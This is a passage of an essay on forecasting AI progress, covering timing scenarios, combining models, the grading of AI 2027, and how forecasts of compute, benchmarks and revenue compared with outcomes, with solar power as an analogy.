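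Timing forecasts have a similar problem. Suppose five steps must happen in a row, each with a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking two years. A scenario that uses the most likely duration for each step takes two and a half years. If the delays are independent, that total has only an 8% chance, and the most likely total is five and a half years, with two of the steps delayed. If one common cause made all the steps fast or slow together, the chance of finishing in two and a half years would rise to 60%, which is the maximum possible.

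Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Readers who took the scenario as the group's central forecast would therefore have expected AGI earlier than the group did.

A scenario gives forecasters something to measure progress against. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures of progress were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the 65% figure to about 75%. In November, however, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to research, the measure that matters most to the software loop, was five months ahead of the scenario.

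### Combining models that disagree

The simplest way to combine two models is to average their dates, but this can produce a date that neither model supports. If one model predicts AGI around 2028 and another predicts it around 2036, the average is 2032, even though both might predict that little happens that year.

A forecaster can account for both possibilities with a weighted mixture, giving each model a weight and taking the weighted average of their probabilities for each date. If one model gives an 80% chance of an event by 2030, the other gives 10%, and both have equal weight, the mixture gives 45%. The AI Futures Project combined its three methods for forecasting the date of full coding automation this way, with the most weight on coding uplift.

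The weights should change when one model predicts events better than another. Suppose two models start with equal weight, and then something happens that the first gave a 4% chance and the second gave 20%. By Bayes' rule, the second model's weight rises from 50% to 20/24, or 83%. Filtering the runs of a single model can't update these weights, because it doesn't compare that model with another.

A mixture of models can't include those nobody has thought of, so forecasters usually shift the combined forecast later and widen it. In December 2025, Lifland moved the median for full coding automation from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to account for unknown errors and possible data shortages. In August, Halstead lowered the estimated chance of reaching that milestone by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Such adjustments are hard to check, but leaving them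 out would treat the model as certainly correct.

Forecasters can use cruder methods as a check. For example, the AI Futures Project noted that leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion in late 2025 and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, close to the output of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Every earlier technology boom levelled off long before reaching that scale. Like the growth in chip spending, this trend can last only if AI transforms the economy.

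The table compares what the methods give for 2030 to 2035.

| Method | Result | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model with newer data | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s | December 2025 |
| *GATE* with median inputs | AGI in 2034 | December 2025 |
| METR's eight-input model | 99% of AI research automated in about 2032 | February 2026 |
| AI Futures Model, adjusted by Lifland | 50% chance of full coding automation by mid-2032 | December 2025 |
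| AI Futures Model, adjusted by Halstead | Full coding automation: 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | August 2026 |
| AI Futures Project, after METR's finding | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, if compute slows | Month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 | 2025 |
| Metaculus and Manifold | 50% chance of AGI by 2030 | December 2025 |
| Survey of AI academics | Machines better than people at every task: median of 2047 | 2023 |
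| METR's pilot panel | Threefold acceleration before 2029: 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) | August 2025 |

These results are for different events, so averaging the column would make no sense. The older forecasts were made before the faster progress of 2026 and would probably give earlier dates if they were made now. Only Halstead's forecast gives probabilities for both ends of the period, and none of the methods gives a joint forecast of compute and capabilities in 2035.

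If the November forecast is right, AI will take over AI research before 2030, so all of 2030 to 2035 falls in the period for which the models have the least data. The chip, energy and economic loops that the AI Futures Model leaves out would also matter most in that period.

### Signs that would change a forecast

Some forecasters say in advance what would change their minds, which makes it harder to explain away a surprise afterwards. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that AI revenue growing 4-fold or more in 2026 would point to earlier dates, and 2-fold or less to later ones. Kokotajlo also planned to watch time horizons and coding uplift. By April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for full coding automation had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

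Revenue has since gone well past the 4-fold mark. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. OpenAI has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so part of the speedup comes from Anthropic becoming a larger share of the total. Two equally large companies growing 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year would together grow 6.8-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, even though neither company's growth had sped up. A good indicator would separate this effect from a real acceleration.

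Stating percentiles also helps forecasters notice when a forecast is off. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. A model reached roughly 12 hours within weeks, and in early March Cotra said the forecast was probably too low.

AI companies set their own thresholds, but these work only if people can tell when a model has crossed one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

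Better measurements would make such disputes easier to settle. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics to track how much AI research is automated and whether human oversight can keep up. Cunningham and colleagues want labs to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

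Most of these indicators track the software loop, but the slower loops give earlier warning. Unless AI greatly shortens construction, a chip factory that opens in 2032 has to be under way by 2027 or 2028, so counting new factory projects over the next two years would show fairly well whether chip production can grow quickly in the early 2030s.

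## How well have forecasts of AI progress done so far?

Nobody can check forecasts for the early 2030s yet, but the results of shorter-term forecasts show some patterns. Since 2024, most forecasters have underestimated what AI can do and how much money it earns. They seem to have done better on computing power, though few people have scored those forecasts.

### Compute and power

Epoch AI's 2024 projection of training compute started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and assumed that the compute used in the largest runs would grow 4-fold a year from mid-2024. That implies a largest run of about 8 × 10^26 FLOP by September 2026, about a third of the way to the projection's end date. OpenAI used nearly 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, so the projection looks accurate so far.

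The forecast looks worse if the same growth rate is applied from GPT-4 in March 2023. That gives 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, well over twice what OpenAI used. Llama 3.1 used only a third of the compute that growth from GPT-4 implied, so a projection that starts from Llama 3.1 is lower and easier to match. Epoch AI was also estimating what would be feasible by 2030, not what developers would choose to do.

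Epoch AI estimated the electric power of North America's AI data centres at 3 GW at the end of 2023 and thought 30 GW was achievable by 2030. That path gives 6.5 GW for the end of 2025, or about 8 GW with cooling. The actual figure was probably 9 to 12 GW, assuming that 60% to 80% of the AI chips sold worldwide were running and that 72% of those were in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the 72% in *The Epoch Brief* as the US share of computing power since 2022. Power has therefore grown somewhat faster than projected, but the comparison depends on multiplying several rough estimates.

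In 2024, another forecaster gave a 33% chance that growth in the number of chips used in leading training runs would slow sharply right after GPT-5, because of limits on electricity supply. The largest data centres at the time drew about 150 MW. GPT-5 might need 250 MW, and a model trained on ten times as many chips would need 2,500 MW, a capacity that could take four years to build.

Electricity was less of an obstacle than predicted, and OpenAI had 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. Training runs did fall behind the older trend, but this began with GPT-5 itself, when OpenAI chose not to make another model 100 times larger than the last, according to Transformer. The forecaster was also right that developers would rely more on better software and on letting models think for longer. The prediction was partly correct, but for the wrong reason, and one outcome can't show whether 33% was the right probability.

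Even a perfect forecast of training compute would have been a poor guide to capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used at most 10^26 FLOP. Some of those models were among the most capable in the world at release. A commenter on the post points out that Anthropic's largest models probably used more.

### Capabilities

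In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by superforecasters, the public, AI researchers and company leaders. The comparison included Todd's own forecasts, so it is partly a self-assessment.

The clearest miss was on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard maths problems. In August 2025, Todd, a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, predicted that the best score would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the other panel members predicted lower scores. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, more than three years ahead of Todd's forecast.

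The panel did no better on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd, who had predicted 23% for the end of 2026, reports that the best score at the end of 2025 was 53%. The problems change each quarter, so these scores may not be directly comparable, but both were far ahead of the forecasts.

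Todd did better on METR's time horizon. Most of the panel expected models to complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and models reached that level in April. Todd's forecast of six hours seems to be on track. Of the five formal forecasts Todd scored, three were within the stated range and two were much too slow. Two misses wouldn't show a bias, since both would be too slow a quarter of the time if misses were equally likely in either direction.

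Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of the forecasts assumed a rate between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as equal to going from 10% to 12%, when it is about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

Correcting the scale wouldn't have been enough to forecast FrontierMath scores accurately. The best score rose from 24% at the end of 2024 to 41% a year later, which roughly doubled the odds of a right answer. If the odds had kept growing at that rate, the score would have reached about 55% nine months later.

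Other forecasters got the same benchmark almost exactly right, at least for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest.

| Benchmark | Score at the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
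| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 41% |

The respondents followed AI closely, and many had the advantage of answering after OpenAI reported in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among those who answered before the announcement. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, but they were no more accurate than those who expected this later.

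Forecasts made before ChatGPT became popular also tended to be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts. Superforecasters gave the actual outcomes on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. In July 2025, AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

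Across all 38 resolved questions, many of them not about AI, the two groups were about equally accurate. The superforecasters struggled with AI in particular. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat the formula, partly because many questions were about slow-moving trends, which such a formula predicts well.

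The largest error was about research mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. The prize offers $1 million for each of seven famous problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027.

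Superforecasters haven't been the most sceptical group on every question. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, reports when each group expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. The superforecasters' median date was 2028, against 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably drawn level. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the comparison uses human forecasts from 2024. The objection is fair, and drawing level isn't the same as winning, but the superforecasters' date of 2028 no longer looks early.

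### Revenue and wider effects

The AI Digest respondents forecast revenue much less accurately than benchmark scores. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many of them also assumed that revenue would grow 2- to 3-fold a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting figure, their assumed growth would have given at most $19 billion.

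A year later, superforecasters still guessed too low. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd estimates that the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may turn out too high. In October, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relayed a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections.

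Outside the AI companies, the errors were smaller or were in the opposite direction. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. They also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The AI Digest respondents thought 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

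### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusual because it predicted compute, capabilities, money and politics in a single scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025. Compute was mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the largest training run. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model at that time scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion several months later than predicted.

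Their overall figure, 65% of the predicted pace, depends on how they combined the results. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. Progress on time horizons was at 104% of the pace in the group's model but 66% of the pace on its published graph, because the graph contained an error.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, partly because they dropped some older predictions. They considered their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error, because the poll they had chosen to measure it showed no increase. The scenario also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. It was roughly right in predicting that Chinese models would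 trail the leading American ones by six months, since Epoch AI's capabilities index shows a gap of about four.

Revenue was well ahead of the forecast by then. Todd notes that *AI 2027* predicted $38 billion in annualised revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Many readers had thought the scenario far too aggressive. The people who wrote it are also grading it, but they published their predictions and results in a spreadsheet that anyone can check.

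### Are combined effects harder to forecast?

If errors multiply when feedback loops interact, forecasts should be most accurate for single inputs and least accurate for combined effects. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) offers a rare direct comparison. Forecasters gave a range of possible values for each question, and Prieto checked where in that range the true value fell. If the forecasters were unbiased, the true value should have fallen in the top half about as often as in the bottom half.

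Forecasts on the 69 settled questions showed no bias overall, but forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated both compute and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though this may be due to chance. The compute questions included the total computing power of the world's top 500 supercomputers, which is a poor indicator of AI training because those machines mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions closed before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

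More recent forecasts are in different units, but they are easier to compare after converting each error into time.

| Forecast | Type | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, from Llama 3.1 | Input | about 2 months early |
| Largest training run, from GPT-4 | Input | about 8 months late |
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | Capability | over 3 years early |
| A Millennium Prize problem (AI researchers) | Capability | about 28 years early |
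| Revenue at the end of 2025 (AI Digest survey) | Combined | about 5 months early |
| $90 billion in revenue (superforecasters) | Combined | at least 5 months early |

"Early" means progress came sooner than predicted. The revenue errors are small when measured in time because revenue was growing 4.8-fold a year, so a forecast that was wrong by a factor of two would be off by only about five months.

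By this measure, capabilities were harder to predict than anything else in the table, including combined effects. But the capability forecasts also covered the longest periods, so we can't tell whether their type or their length made them less accurate. Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts of about two years were less accurate than those of under a year, but that range is too short to show whether length explains the difference.

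The record also comes almost entirely from years when the feedback loops were weak. Forecasters were right about GDP because AI had not yet changed it much, so their success doesn't show that they could predict GDP in a year when AI did. The best test so far is AI's contribution to its own research, where METR's finding at Anthropic surprised even the forecasters who had built a model of this loop. That is a bad sign, but it is one case and depends on METR's estimate being right. The record is too short to show whether forecasts of combined effects have larger errors than forecasts of inputs.

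### Solar power

Energy forecasters have a much longer record of forecasting a feedback loop. Over several decades, the price of solar panels fell by about a fifth each time total production doubled. Lower prices led people to buy more panels, and the extra production lowered prices again.

In 2009, when the world had about 23 GW of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency projected 244 GW by 2030. The world passed that in 2016. The projection implied growth of about 12% a year, but capacity grew about 40% a year through 2016. The agency repeatedly raised its projections, but for much of the 2010s its main scenarios still showed yearly installations levelling off soon after publication, while actual installations kept rising.

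The agency can reasonably say in its defence that its main scenarios show what would happen under the policies governments have adopted or announced, and that it doesn't present them as predictions. But holding policy fixed left out one of the main ways in which growth led to more growth. German subsidies created a market, Chinese manufacturers built factories to supply it, and cheaper panels made it easier for other governments to support solar power.

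Solar power shows that experts can underestimate a feedback loop for more than a decade, even while they correct their numbers every year. But people remember solar power because the loop worked, so it doesn't show that experts usually make this mistake. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity was also supposed to get cheaper as companies built more plants. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median superforecaster expected it to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median expert $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

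### Why the next error could go the other way

Most of the forecasts that can be scored so far are short-term. Only 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament have resolved, and the next group will resolve in 2030. So far, participants' accuracy on short-term questions has barely correlated with their views on long-term risks, so the scores are no guide to whose view of the 2030s to trust.

The results also depend on whose predictions a reviewer collects. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public claims, such as Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five of its 12 claims had settled by August, and four of those were too optimistic. Todd also found company leaders too optimistic, though only a little, since what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18. But 18 months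 is three times as long as promised, which is more than a little late, and a threefold delay on a five-year promise would matter a great deal.

Benchmarks bias forecasts in the opposite direction, towards underestimating progress. Researchers design them to be hard for current models, so scores on a new benchmark often start near zero, where a forecast has more room to be too low than too high. Lists of things AI can't do have the same bias. One forecaster's list for 2026 included playing a game like Pokémon at the level of a typical ten-year-old, and *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) concedes that this prediction seems to have failed by June, when Anthropic's Fable finished one of the games in about 50 hours.

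Most of the recent underestimates also missed the same acceleration in progress after 2024, which raised benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue together. Their errors are therefore far from independent, and even a dozen of them are weak evidence about the next few years.

Forecasters can also overcorrect for their mistakes. Lifland's median date for AI taking over coding was 2030 at the time of *AI 2027*. By December 2025 it had moved to mid-2032, even though the group had made the milestone slightly easier to reach. By August 2026 it was back to January 2030, and evidence since then has pointed to even earlier dates. Someone who now shortens every forecast to make up for the misses of 2025 and 2026 could make the same mistake if spending on chips levels off around 2028.
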